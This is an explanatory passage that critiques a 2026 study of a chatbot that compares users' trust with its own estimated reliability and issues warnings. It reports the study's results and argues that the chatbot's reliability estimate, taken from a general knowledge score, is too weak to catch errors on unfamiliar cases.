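The chatbot in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) continuously estimates the user's trust and the AI's reliability, and steps in when they diverge. It estimates trust mainly from whether the user accepts each answer, and partly from ratings. When estimated trust exceeds estimated reliability by more than a set margin, between 0.06 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbot warns the user to check the output carefully. When trust is too low, it tells the user that the system generally performs well.

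Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance and law, in 144 recorded steps. On its own, the warning had little effect, leaving estimated trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 occasions when trust was too high. Users also missed many of the faults the researchers had deliberately introduced, and their estimated trust didn't change after 16 of 25 such faults.

Correcting the chatbot's answer appeared to work better, narrowing the gap between users' trust and the system's estimate of its own reliability all six times trust was too high. But a correction automatically raises that estimate, so the gap can shrink without users becoming more careful. The study also had very few participants and no comparison group, so it is better evidence about the design than about users.

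The estimate of reliability is the weakest part of that design. It started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test unrelated to the tasks. As a result, the chatbot began every session by classifying the user as too distrustful. After that, the estimate changed only when a human observer recorded a fault or an improvement. An ordinary office has no such observer, and if it did, the observer could correct the answer directly.

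A general score would also miss the error region in the running example. If a user trusted the AI 95% on an unfamiliar case, the chatbot would find no gap between that trust and the general score, so it would give no warning. It would need a separate estimate of the AI's reliability on unfamiliar cases, based on enough checked answers to be dependable.
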